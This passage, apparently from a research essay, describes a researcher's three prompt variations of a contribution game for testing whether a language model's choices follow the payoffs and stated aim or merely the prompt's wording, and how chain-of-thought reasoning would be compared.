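- She multiplies contributions by five instead of two, so that 100 points return 125 to the player who gives them. A model that plans for points will contribute. One that repeats the textbook verdict on such games will tend to keep its points.
- She replaces a word that has no bearing on the payoffs, as Perrault and Wilder did with "continuation" and "fork". Only a model that is responding to the prompt should change its choice.
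- She announces that the points are worthless and that only the group's total matters. A planner will start to contribute, but a model with a scoring habit will go on collecting points for itself.

She would need to run all three with and without reasoning. If reasoning made the model's choices depend more on the payoffs and the stated aim, and less on the prompt's wording, that would be good evidence that the model had planned. If it made the choices depend more on the wording, longer chains of thought would mostly be giving the wording more time to influence the model.
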